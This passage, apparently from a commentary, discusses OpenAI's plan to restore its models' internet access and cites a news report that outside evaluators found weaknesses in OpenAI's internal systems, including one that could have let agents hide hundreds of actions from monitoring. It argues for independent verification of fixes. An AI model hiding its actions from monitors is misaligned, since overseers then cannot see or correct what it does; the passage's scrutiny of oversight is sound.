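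But OpenAI will restore internet access when it considers its safeguards adequate, and has again given no measurable criterion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. If OpenAI needed their confirmation before reconnecting its models to the internet, the decision would no longer rest entirely with the company that wants to resume.
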